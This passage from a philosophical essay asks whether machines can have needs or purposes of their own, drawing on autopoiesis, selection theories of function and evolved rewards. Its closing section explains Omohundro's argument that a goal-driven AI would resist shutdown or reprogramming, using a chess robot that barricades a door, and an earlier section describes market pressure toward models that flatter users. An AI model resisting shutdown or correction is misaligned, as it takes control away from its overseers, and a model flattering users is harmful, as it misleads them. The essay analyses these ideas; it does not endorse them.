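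If low charge felt bad to a robot, charge would matter to it. But Solms's argument doesn't show that only feeling can rank needs and detect whether an action is helping. Keramati and Gutkin's formula merges all the needs into a single drive, but their learning system can also use the separate variables, and an engineer could add a rule that overheating always comes before low charge. A robot built this way could rank its needs and detect progress, and we would have no particular reason to think it felt anything.

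People can also have needs they don't feel. Blood pressure is one of Ashby's essential variables, and it can be dangerously high for years in someone who feels well. That person needs treatment the whole time but will probably want it only after a doctor has taken a reading.

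## Need as the upkeep of a self-producing body

A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself to exist. The chemical reactions inside it, its metabolism, turn nutrients into new proteins and fats, some of which go into the membrane around the cell. The membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. Without it, they would drift into the surrounding water, the reactions would stop, and the cell could make no more membrane.

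In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use a later definition of Varela's, which has two conditions. The parts of the system must continually regenerate the network of processes that makes them, and they must form a unit distinct from its surroundings. A car factory fails the first condition because it makes cars, not its own machinery. A cell meets both conditions and is also precarious.

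### From self-production to concern

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that organisms have purposes and machines don't because an organism's existence is precarious. He compared an animal with a torpedo that steers towards its target. Both correct their course by feedback, so their behaviour can look equally purposeful. But a machine still exists when its feedback mechanism is at rest, while an organism exists only as long as it stays active. Froese and Ziemke describe the organism's way of existing as "being by doing". Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with continuing to exist because it could cease to exist at any moment.

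Jonas also wrote that organisms have a "needful freedom". A cell constantly replaces its molecules, so it does not depend on any particular ones, but it does need a supply of new ones. Things are therefore good or bad for the cell depending on whether they help or hinder it in continuing to make itself. A designer does not have to supply this standard, and an engineer could not change it by resetting a threshold.

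But self-production alone doesn't quite give us this standard, because it has no degrees. Suppose the sugar around a bacterium starts to run out. As long as the bacterium is still producing itself, nothing bad has happened by this test. Once it dies, there is nothing left for the shortage to be bad for.

In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a solution he called adaptivity. As Froese and Ziemke explain, an adaptive system distinguishes between moving towards the limits of what it can survive and moving away from them, and it acts to reverse direction when it gets close to a limit. Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units, and the store is at 40 and falling by 5 a minute. A cell without adaptivity carries on as before and dies after six minutes. An adaptive cell responds to the fall, perhaps by swimming somewhere else while it still has the energy to swim. For that cell,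 a store of 20 units and falling can be worse than a store of 15 and rising.

Ashby's homeostat would not count as adaptive, since it changed its settings only after a magnet had crossed the limit. But Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to warm up before they got cold, so machines can have something like adaptivity. On Froese and Ziemke's view, such machines would still lack purposes of their own, because somebody else set their limits.

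### Two requirements for an artificial agent

Froese and Ziemke turned these ideas into two design requirements for what they call enactive AI. The system must generate its own identity "at some level of description", and it must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings to stay within viable limits.

Froese and Ziemke use a hypothetical robot described by Bourgine and Stewart to show why regulation is not enough. The robot moves around on a table and has to avoid both standing still and falling off the edge, and Bourgine and Stewart counted it as cognitive. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that it must also stay on one side of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, though crossing makes no difference to the robot and matters only to the experimenter.

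The example is more convincing for the line than for the edge, because a robot that falls off a table may break, whatever rules anyone has written. Froese and Ziemke could answer that the robot's activity does not hold it together, since it would stay in one piece if it stood still for a week.

Froese and Ziemke call the first requirement the hard problem of enactive AI. To meet it, an engineer would have to arrange conditions in which an agent forms by itself and then behaves in the desired way, rather than assemble the agent from finished parts. They think this rules out even artificial evolution, because a designer still has to specify the individuals that compete. Machines that met the requirement might be sturdier. A thermostat keeps a house warm but does nothing about the rust on its own contacts, whereas a cell also maintains the machinery that regulates it.

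The requirement may not need to be so strict. Froese and Ziemke say that we can tell whether something is autopoietic from what kind of system it is, without knowing where it came from. Suppose one chemist mixes ingredients that form a living cell overnight, and another puts together an identical cell molecule by molecule. By their test the two cells are equally autopoietic, even though the second chemist planned every detail. Direct design may be impractical, but it can't by itself prevent something from having a purpose of its own.

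### Jaeger's three differences

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) uses the same tradition to argue that AI systems, including large language models, are not agents. It gives three differences between organisms and algorithms.

Organisms produce themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, the chemical conditions inside the cell let those proteins fold into working shapes, and some of the folded proteins maintain those conditions by controlling what crosses the membrane. Jaeger infers that an organism has a basic goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. People supply an algorithm's instructions, data and computer, so he concludes that its goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside".

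Second, organisms have no separation between hardware and software. A cell's genes are a little like software, and the enzymes that read them are a little like hardware, but the cell makes those enzymes by reading its genes. A program does not build the processor it runs on, and people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works.

Third, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where most problems are not clearly defined. Even a bacterium has to distinguish food from poison. An algorithm lives in a small world of data and instructions in a form somebody has already defined. This is mainly an argument about intelligence, and it is one reason Jaeger expects general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biology laboratory.

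The argument about purpose depends mostly on self-production. Jaeger infers that an algorithm's goals are imposed from outside because the algorithm doesn't produce itself. This follows only if every goal comes either from self-production or from an outside agent. The CoinRun agent seems to be a counterexample, because nobody wanted it to run to the wall. Jaeger says of machine learning in general that programmers specify goals so indirectly that people can be deceived about where the goals come from. But the CoinRun researchers specified their goal quite directly. Jaeger could reasonably say instead that the agent had a mere tendency and no goal, but then there was no goal for anyone to impose.

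Jaeger also defines a machine as a mechanism on which an external agent has imposed a purpose. If an algorithm running on a computer is a machine in this sense, it has an imposed purpose by definition, and the facts about self-production add no support for that conclusion.

A self-producing body can also serve other people's goals. Drug manufacturers grow bacteria with an added human gene that makes them produce insulin. Such a bacterium feeds and rebuilds itself like any other, but it also makes insulin because people want it, so it has a derived purpose as well as any purpose of its own. Jaeger's comparison therefore supports a more modest conclusion than his, that self-production is one way to have a goal nobody assigned and that current AI systems don't produce themselves.

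### Whether a computer could reproduce this organisation

Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-producing processes but thinks any simulation of an organism must remain incomplete. He relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that organisms are fundamentally different from machines.

Rosen's starting point was that a cell needs catalysts, such as enzymes, to make its reactions happen fast enough. Enzymes wear out, so something has to replace them, and whatever does this will wear out too. If every replacement required new machinery from outside, the series would never end. Rosen concluded that an organism must be "closed to efficient causation", which means that it must itself make all the catalysts it needs. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) describes this part of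 his work as uncontroversial. The dispute is over his further claim that an organism is not a mechanism and that no computer can fully simulate one.

Rosen offered a mathematical proof of that claim. Chu and Ho set out to evaluate it in *A Category Theoretical Argument Against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), noting that nobody had yet done so even though the proof was famous. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they traced it to two crucial assumptions, one of which is that, for mechanisms, analysing a system into parts is the reverse of building it up from parts. They concluded that the proof was flawed, and Rosen's defenders called their conclusions wrong and irrelevant.

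Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) expressed Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language for writing functions. A function in this language can take other functions, or even itself, as input, so a circle of functions that help to produce one another is not a problem in principle. They thought this opened the way to computer simulations of closure, though they called the status of Rosen's claim uncertain. Jaeger cites their work as a sign that programs can capture the circular organisation of living things, which is somewhat at odds with his reliance on Rosen.

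The dispute has limited bearing on purpose. Programs could still approximate cells if Rosen was right, and chemists could still try to build an artificial cell. Even if he was wrong, and a program might reproduce everything a cell does, we would still have to ask whether the program needed anything.

### Simulated metabolisms and robots that repair themselves

When a simulated cell starves, the numbers representing its membrane change, but the computer works just as well. The simulation keeps running because a power station supplies electricity and technicians replace faulty parts. Froese and Ziemke report that opinions differ on whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing. They mostly treat such models as tools for thinking, and Varela described his own simulations as a kind of proof of concept.

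One could argue that the simulated cell does maintain itself, because patterns in a computer's memory are as real as patterns of molecules, and the cell's pattern really does break up if it fails to mend its membrane. The phrase "at some level of description" in Froese and Ziemke's own requirement seems to allow for this. But the pattern breaks up only because the program includes a rule that neglected membranes decay, and a programmer could delete that rule as easily as change what is safe for the pets in *Creatures*.

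We can imagine a program that comes closer to a bacterium. Most computers store the bits they are working on as electric charges, which leak away so quickly that a separate circuit has to keep rewriting them. Suppose an engineer switched off this circuit and left a program to rewrite its own bits. If the program got stuck in a long calculation, its bits would soon be lost. It would therefore be precarious in the real world, and it would have to expend energy to persist, which Jaeger says an algorithm cannot do. But it would not be self-producing, since it would not make the chips it runs on. Anyone who had kept a copy could also load it again.

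A robot that repaired itself might do better. Given an arm and a box of spare wheels, the cleaning robot could replace a worn wheel, but a factory would have made the spare, and nothing would replace a worn arm. A second arm would let each arm repair the other. A printer that turned plastic pellets into wheels, arms and more printers would let the robot make much of itself. It would meet Varela's first condition if all its parts, including the ones that did the repairs, came from its own activity. Computer chips would be the main obstacle. Jaeger points out that software can already reconfigure some chips, but only within limits that somebody set in advance.

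Demanding that the robot make everything it needs would be unfair, since human beings can't make vitamin C and have to eat it. A robot that collected finished chips from its surroundings would be in a similar position, although a chip comes with far more ready-made organisation than a vitamin.

Being able to survive a power cut also should not disqualify a robot from having needs, provided that it has to keep rebuilding itself whenever it is running. Froese and Ziemke write that a living being that ceases its operations is no longer a living being, whereas a robot remains the same system when it is off. But clinics can keep human embryos frozen for years, during which the embryos do nothing to maintain themselves, and many go on developing after they are thawed. A robot that had to keep rebuilding itself would need materials for much the same reason as a cell does, even if its builders also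 wanted it to clean floors.

### Keeping options open

Nobody has to wait for such a robot to experiment with need. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose an agent that tries to keep its options open. It maximises its empowerment, which is the amount of information that its actions can carry into what it later senses:

E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

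Here A is the agent's action, S is what it senses afterwards, and H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once we know A. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing between the actions.

If an agent can reliably bring about four outcomes and tell them apart, choosing each equally often makes H(S) equal to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. If two of its four actions have the same result, it can bring about only three outcomes, and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. Unreliable actions also lower empowerment. Two actions with different effects give 1 bit, but if each has the other's effect one time in ten, they give only about 0.53 bits. A dead agent has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

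Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment is a better guide to survival than a robot's energy level, because a robot with a full battery can still be switched off. Switching it off always reduces its empowerment to zero, so a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to prevent this. On a windy bridge, it would treat the edge as riskier than the middle, since being blown off would leave it unable to act. The designer doesn't have to list death or wind as things to avoid. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents that maximised empowerment could stay alive when energy was scarce.

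How well this works depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a robot with an hour's charge must choose between two rooms. In one it can light any one of four lamps. The other has a dock that holds the robot still for an hour while it charges, after which it can light any one of four lamps there. If the robot considers only the next half-hour, the first room offers 2 bits and the second offers none. If it looks two hours ahead, the first room offers nothing, because the battery will be flat, and the second offers 2 bits. A robot that looked only half an hour ahead would therefore choose the first room and run out of power.

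Guckelsberger and Salge also argue that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero achieves organisational closure, Varela's broader term for processes that sustain one another and form a unit. The agent uses its ability to act to preserve that ability. This resembles what a cell does, but an agent can do it without making or repairing any part of itself. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that maximising empowerment cannot create a precarious existence. An indestructible robot could still prefer places with many doors without needing any of them.

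### An agent whose health only declines

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a simulated agent that is precarious by design. The agent starts with 350 units of health and can never recover what it loses. In each encounter, one of eight partners makes a request. The agent can answer it and either appeal for protection or propose an exchange of favours. It can also refuse, with or without an appeal. Refusing in silence itself uses no health, refusing with an appeal uses a little, and answering uses more. The agent also ages during each encounter unless the partner protects it. It loses about 4 units of health in an unprotected encounter at first and about 6 once its health has fallen to 175, because damage makes it more fragile.

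The reward is the change in the agent's expected remaining life. If an encounter reduces that from 40 further encounters to 39, the reward is −1. The agent learns from experience which way of speaking is likely to win protection from which partner. In one comparison, agents that used these distinctions lived about one and a half encounters longer than copies that pooled all their experience, a gain of 5 to 6 per cent.

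Chen and Chen then continued the same agents under three sets of rules. Under the first, damage was permanent. Under the second, the program restored the agent's health after every encounter. Under the third, health never changed and the agent earned points instead. The agents still tended to speak in ways that won protection under all three, but a good choice of words left an agent healthier at the next encounter only when damage was permanent. That last result was inevitable, because a program that restores every agent's health removes any difference between them. The agent's health also influenced its choices more when damage was permanent, but the difference was less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (completely different ones).

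To make this comparison, Chen and Chen saved each agent and continued copies of it in different ways, so death was permanent only within one continuation, and they could have started again from the saved version. The agent's preference for survival was also easy to change. It came from a formula Chen and Chen wrote, in which a longer remaining life counts as better. With a minus sign in front of that formula, the agent would have learned to avoid protection and die sooner. They acknowledge that the agent doesn't produce itself or generate its own standards of success, and they treat building one that does as a stronger goal that they did not attempt.

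### Why survival should be good for anything

A bacterium keeps itself going because of how it is organised, not because of a formula whose sign someone could reverse. But we can still ask why keeping itself going should be *good* for the bacterium, rather than just what bacteria do. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that a meaningful perspective does not logically follow from precarious existence, and they ask readers to judge the idea by how coherent a theory it produces. This is more cautious than *Position* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026), which holds that self-producing life is necessary for being a conscious subject.

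A candle flame shows how far self-maintenance can fall short of need. The flame's heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and more heat turns it into vapour that burns. The flame constantly replaces its matter, exists only as long as it burns, and could go out at any moment. It fits the description "being by doing" very well, yet hardly anyone thinks a draught is bad for it.

Jaeger argues that organisms differ from flames because they use energy to build constraints, which are structures such as membranes and enzymes that direct the flow of matter and energy. These constraints help build more constraints, whereas a flame does not make its own wick. Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity also distinguishes the two, because a flame does nothing to keep itself burning when the wax runs low.

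Both answers distinguish organisms from flames, but neither explains why the difference should make survival good for organisms. A flame that built its own wick would be a more elaborate self-sustaining process. If continuing is not good for an ordinary flame, a defender of either answer has to explain why it would be good for this one.

Defenders can reply that when we call sugar good for a bacterium, we mean only that it helps the bacterium maintain the organisation that makes it a bacterium, and that nothing further needs explaining. This is an ordinary use of "good for", close to Anscombe's remark about what plants need. It is enough to show that the bacterium has needs, and arguably a purpose that nobody assigned, but not that it has desires, because nothing in the reply requires the bacterium to represent sugar as good.

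The reply is also harder to apply to people, whose purposes can conflict with their survival. Jaeger calls suicide a tragic exception and says that overcoming the survival instinct takes considerable effort. But the strength of the instinct doesn't show that survival is always good for a person. Someone with a painful terminal illness may refuse a treatment that would give her another month, and she may be right about what is good for her.

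A defender could say that self-maintenance explains where purposes first come from, without determining what every later purpose must be. The theory has some room for this, since Varela applied organisational closure to nervous systems and even social systems. On that view, a person might act to maintain a way of life or a community at the expense of her body. This seems to fit human life better, but it weakens the case against machines. If a pattern of activity can have purposes that go against the body's survival, we need a further reason to think the pattern must depend on a living body.

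Self-sacrifice is common in other animals too. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting usually stays in the skin and the bee dies. Jaeger explains most such cases by inclusive fitness, the idea that an organism can pass on its genes by helping its relatives reproduce. This is a good explanation of why bees sting, but it relies on what stinging did for the relatives of earlier bees rather than on how a bee maintains its own body. That makes it a historical explanation, and Froese and Ziemke contrast their own approach with historical ones. They could instead treat the colony as the self-maintaining system and the bee as a replaceable part, like a skin cell. But many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs and die around the time the eggs hatch, and an octopus has no colony to maintain.

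## Purpose that comes from natural or artificial selection

Natural selection helps explain why an octopus starves beside her eggs. Mothers that stayed with their eggs presumably left more young than mothers that swam off to feed, and the young inherited the tendency to stay. On the historical account of purpose, her behaviour is for protecting eggs because protecting eggs is why the behaviour still exists, even though it does her own body no good.

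### Why hearts are for pumping

Larry Wright reduced the idea to two conditions in a 1973 article. An effect is a thing's function if the thing is there because it has that effect, and the effect results from the thing's being there. Under these conditions, pumping is a function of the heart, but making a thumping noise is not. Doctors find the noise useful, but animals would still have hearts if hearts were silent.

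The two conditions also fit things that obviously have no function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose gas hose springs a leak and who is knocked out by the gas before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the escaping gas is a consequence of the leak, but nobody would say that the leak is *for* letting out gas. Ruth Millikan excluded such cases in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) by requiring a history of copying, which the leak lacks. On her account, a heart is for pumping because it is roughly a copy of earlier hearts, whose pumping helped their owners live to pass them on.

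Selection history also explains how a thing can fail at its purpose. A badly diseased heart can't pump, and nearly all sperm die without reaching an egg, but we can still work out what they are for from the ancestors that succeeded. An account based only on what a thing does now has more trouble explaining such failures.

Donald Davidson described the standard problem case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson was writing about meaning, and thought that Swampman couldn't recognise people he had never met or mean anything by his words. But Swampman also has no ancestors, so on Millikan's account his heart isn't for pumping and his eyes aren't for seeing.

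Millikan accepted this. She wanted a theory of what functions actually are, and such a theory doesn't have to fit our intuitions about a freak coincidence, just as chemists don't have to count a liquid as water merely because it looks and tastes like it.

Her reply works better for functions than for needs. If Swampman wandered for days without drinking, he would die, as Davidson would have. It is hard to believe that his search for a stream has no purpose merely because his body is new. Wright's looser conditions would give Swampman's heart a function after an hour, since by then it is still alive because it has been pumping blood to its own muscle. But they would also give the leak a function. The heart differs from the leak because it sustains a body that in turn sustains the heart, which is a difference in organisation, not ancestry. Selection explains how nearly all such bodies came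 to exist, but Swampman suggests that a body can have needs without selection.

### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett drew a more radical conclusion from natural selection in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He describes a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. If someone in New York inserts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight, the machine accepts it by mistake. But if the owner ships the machine to Panama to take those coins, accepting one is correct. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but its purpose depends on what people use it for.

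He then asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You could spend the time frozen in a capsule, but something has to supply the capsule with energy and keep it out of danger. A fixed building couldn't move if its supply ran out, so you design a giant robot to carry the capsule. You can't foresee what the robot will encounter, including rival robots with sleepers of their own. It therefore has to find its own energy, decide when to cooperate and set itself new goals. It may even come to act against your interests. However clever the robot is, a critic of AI would say that its purposes derive from yours, because you built it to protect you.

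Dennett points out that the same reasoning applies to us. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to preserve its sleeper, ours are derived because we exist to preserve our genes. Anyone who insists that our purposes are really ours should allow the same for the robot. Dennett concludes that nobody has the underived purposes the critics had in mind, so all purpose is derived.

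The best reply is again that evolution had no purpose from which ours could derive, since genes don't want anything. Dennett thinks this doesn't matter, because natural selection can produce reasons that nobody has thought of. The reason a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest is that this leaves it more food, though the chick doesn't know this. But if that reason is real, it didn't derive from anyone's purpose. If it is only a way of speaking, our purposes have nothing to derive from. Either way, a series of derived purposes has to start with one that isn't derived.

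This reply does not rule out a weaker version of Dennett's conclusion. A machine's purposes could be its own even though somebody built it, just as the hunger of a sheep assembled in a laboratory would be the sheep's own.

We can also ask whom a purpose serves. Suppose the sleeper dies in the fiftieth year and the robot, failing to detect it, keeps collecting energy for more than three centuries. This benefits nobody, unless things can go well or badly for the robot itself. By contrast, eating lunch may do nothing for the genes of a woman who can't have children, but it is still good for her. Their histories don't explain this difference, since the woman and the robot are both doing what their histories shaped them to do.

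### Signals that stand in for death

Natural selection works on populations over many generations, while a hungry animal has to decide whether to eat a particular berry. Heylighen connects selection to such decisions with an idea from Donald T. Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, the study of knowledge as a product of evolution. Campbell held that organisms have evolved "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. For example, an animal spits out a berry that tastes bitter, which could have poisoned it.

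Heylighen traces these selectors back to the membranes of the first cells, which let in food and kept out toxins. Later selectors often stand in for earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull its foot off a thorn before the thorn does serious damage, and an animal that recognises a thorn bush can avoid it before feeling pain. The signals are sometimes wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but animals that make such mistakes systematically die out. Heylighen stresses that the selectors work separately and never add up to one overall score, unlike the single drive in Keramati and Gutkin's formula.

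This plausibly explains how a history of selection becomes a preference in an individual. The animal would also spit out a harmless berry that tasted bitter. The function of its dislike comes from its ancestors, but the animal dislikes the taste, not the prospect of leaving fewer descendants.

Heylighen treats reinforcement learning as vicarious selection too. Training weakens whatever produced a program's bad answers, so developers don't have to wait for customers to abandon the program. A trained network therefore has selectors of a kind, but they substitute for rejection by users rather than for death.

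### Usefulness and survival

According to Heylighen, people select AI systems for being useful, whereas natural selection favored organisms that could survive and reproduce by themselves. He thinks animals try to dominate one another because they had to compete for resources. Language models have no such history, so he expects them to flatter their users rather than seek power over them.

Domesticated animals have desires of their own, even though people have bred them for human purposes. People have bred sheep for wool and cattle for milk for thousands of years, and a sheep still looks for grass because it is hungry. Selection for usefulness can even shape an animal's desires. Breeders have selected meat chickens for fast growth, and the birds have such large appetites that farmers ration the ones they keep for breeding, which would otherwise become too fat to lay well. The hunger is still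 the chicken's own, even though people made it stronger for their own purposes and it can harm the bird.

Heylighen could fairly answer that breeders started with animals that already had needs, while AI developers started with systems that had none. The chicken example shows that selection for usefulness doesn't remove an animal's own purposes, but it doesn't show that such selection could create purposes in a system that had none. So his argument again depends more on the models' lack of drives than on what people select them for.

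Competition between models raises a different problem, because a product can survive without being especially useful. Suppose one model solves problems so well that 20 per cent of its users leave each month because they no longer need it. Another model flatters its users, and only 10 per cent leave. After a year, the first has kept about 7 per cent of its original users and the second about 28 per cent. If developers copy whatever kept people subscribed, later models will flatter more, and on Millikan's account the purpose of that flattery will be to keep subscribers. A particular model can also survive because users want to keep it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users within days because so many had complained.

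So the market selects for whatever makes people keep a model, which is closer to selecting for survival than Heylighen's contrast suggests. But GPT-4o did nothing to bring itself back. This selection favours models that affect their users in certain ways. It gives no advantage to a model that maintains its own power supply, because data centre staff already do that. Such a model would have an advantage only if models had to secure their own computing power to stay in use.

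### Evolving what counts as good

In the reinforcement learning described so far, a person wrote the reward. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let simulated creatures inherit their own standards instead. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, the creatures moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each had two neural networks. One rated the creature's current situation, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The other chose where to move and learned from changes in the rating. If a step towards food raised the rating from 3 to 5, the creature became more likely to take that kind of step again.

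Creatures inherited the weights of the first network and the starting weights of the second. They died if they ran out of energy or met a predator, and reproduced, with mutations, once they had stored enough energy. Ackley and Littman did not score them in any other way. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest on average before dying out. Populations that only learned lasted almost as long, and populations that only evolved died out much sooner.

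The inherited standards mattered most in early generations. The genes for rating nearby food stayed much the same across the population then, because creatures needed them to learn to approach food. Later, approaching food became an inborn habit, and the genes for rating food began to vary. A creature could then approach food whether or not its rating network rated food as good. A system's behavior therefore may not show what it values.

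In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) looked for the rewards that would serve a learner best. They placed an agent on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry, and a meal satisfied it for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

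Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 ways of rewarding the agent over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding it only for not being hungry, which was exactly what the fitness score measured, worked very badly. The best reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so the penalty for thirst was 0.04. Every reward that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. But too large a penalty made the agent drink so much that it didn't eat enough.

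In a second experiment, food was inside boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of the 54,000 possible rewards still made opening them attractive, so the agent practised on empty boxes, which an observer would probably have called curiosity. When food appeared, the agent was ready to get it.

These results show how selection for one thing can lead an agent to value another for its own sake, as people enjoy play without thinking of its benefits. They don't show that the agent's values were independent of its makers. Singh and colleagues found the thirst penalty by trying every candidate instead of simulating evolution, and they chose it because it did best on a fitness score they had written.

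Like Ackley and Littman, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) used no score in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*. Their agents gained energy by eating and used it by moving and staying alive. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Newborns inherited how rewarding they found food and movement, with small mutations, but had to learn all their skills from scratch. The first generation found food and movement almost neutral.

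After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all the agents in all five runs found food rewarding. For most, its reward value was above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya had expected movement to become slightly unpleasant, since it used energy, and in three runs it did. In the other two it became strongly rewarding, perhaps because this made newborns explore. When food was easy to find, strong preferences for it rarely evolved.

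Kanagawa and Doya did not program these agents to value food, but they did decide what would kill them, and they adjusted the rules so that the population would survive. When they doubled the energy an agent used just to stay alive, nine in ten populations died out. The agents' preferences came from selection, but the dangers that drove selection were only numbers, as in *Creatures*.

### Programs that copy themselves

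In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) also left out reproduction. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as moving along the string, copying a byte or repeating a step. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and separated the halves. The programs could write on themselves and each other, so they often came out changed.

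Nothing in the set-up favoured any program over another. But if a program contains a loop that copies its own bytes onto its partner, the encounter leaves two copies of that program. If every copy converted a new partner in each round, the program could fill the memory in 17 rounds, because doubling 17 times gives 131,072 copies. In practice, copying often failed. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted a working replicator, its copies took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs.

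Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs that started from random programs. They took over in the first 128 rounds in only three runs, so they were probably not there at the start. They also arose about as often without random mutations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators came mostly from programs modifying themselves and one another.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, revised that conclusion. The earlier experiments had detected replicators only after they had taken over, but Knierim and colleagues could test individual programs. When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million tests on average, compared with 29 million for completely random strings. But random strings needed only about 450,000 tests when half their bytes were instructions. Interaction is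 therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, though they need it to spread.

Whether replicators emerge also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with only one kind of instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write took up 60 of the 64 bytes. No replicator arose by itself in that language, even after billions of runs, and none arose in a variant that allowed a replicator of 25 bytes. Although researchers did not design the replicators that emerged in other languages, they chose the conditions that made them likely.

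On Millikan's account, the copying loop in one of these programs has the function of copying, because copying by earlier loops explains why this one exists. Nobody assigned it that function, so selection can give a machine a function without a designer. The claim that the program needs or wants to copy itself goes much further. Copying makes its kind more common, but an individual program that never runs again stays in memory unharmed unless something overwrites it. A program that is about to be overwritten by another does nothing to prevent it.

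In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Hintze asked whether language models can meet a Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and differences in reproductive success. Small language models can meet it, but it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large one to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

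## Self-preserving behaviour in language-model agents

A simple self-copying program can't predict that another program will overwrite it. A system that can predict its own end and act on that prediction may behave differently, even if nobody gave it an instinct to survive.

### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Because the robot can't play chess with its power off, losing power is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it will act to prevent it.

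Suppose the robot has 100 games left to play, each worth 1 point to it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before the first. If it does nothing, it can expect 80 points. If it gives up 5 games to barricade the door, it will play the other 95. In general, a system whose remaining task is worth V, and which faces shutdown with probability p, can expect (1 − p)V if it does nothing and V − c if it prevents the shutdown at a cost of c. Prevention pays when

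pV > c

Here pV is 20 and c is 5, so the robot gains 15 points. With only 20 games left, pV would be 4, and the robot would do better to leave the door alone.

The result also depends on what happens after the shutdown. Suppose the robot's goal is for chess to be played by any robot, and a replacement would play 90 of the 100 games. The risk of shutdown then lowers the expected score by only 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, which is less than the barricade would. If the replacement would play more games than the original, the original has a reason to let itself be replaced. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger can take control.

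Omohundro calls self-protection a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, rather than a distance from a set point. In the terms used so far, it is an instrumental goal, and he doesn't mention needs in arguing that it will arise. If the robot's owner gave it the goal of minimising the amount of chess in the world, it would need as much electricity as before, but it might now have a reason to switch itself off.

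Omohundro applies the same reasoning to changes of goal. If the owner wants to reprogram the robot to play draughts, the robot can expect to play much less chess, so it has a reason to resist. A machine might therefore fiercely defend a goal that somebody else gave it, so such resistance may not show that the goal has become the machine's own.

The argument applies only to systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences, including the consequences of being switched off. The CoinRun agent made no such predictions, and the cleaning robot follows a fixed routine when it returns to its dock. Language-model agents can at least write out this kind of reasoning about almost any task.

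### Three explanations of survival behaviour

If a language-model agent in a simulated world refuses to walk into a fire, it may be because the model learned to continue human writing, in which characters usually try to stay alive. If so, the behaviour should change with the wording and the kind of story, even if the rules of the simulation stay the same. The agent should also do other things that characters in such stories do, such as giving their last food to a stranger.

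The agent may instead avoid the fire because burning would prevent it from finishing its task. If so, its caution should disappear when survival no longer helps, for example because the task is complete or another agent will take over. Whether the fire is called a hazard or an obstacle should make little difference, as long as the agent expects it to have the same effect.

The third explanation is that the agent avoids the fire because it needs to. If so, its behaviour should depend on what actually keeps it running, even when the task or its description changes. A language model needs electricity, working computers and a stored copy of its weights, none of which a simulated fire threatens.

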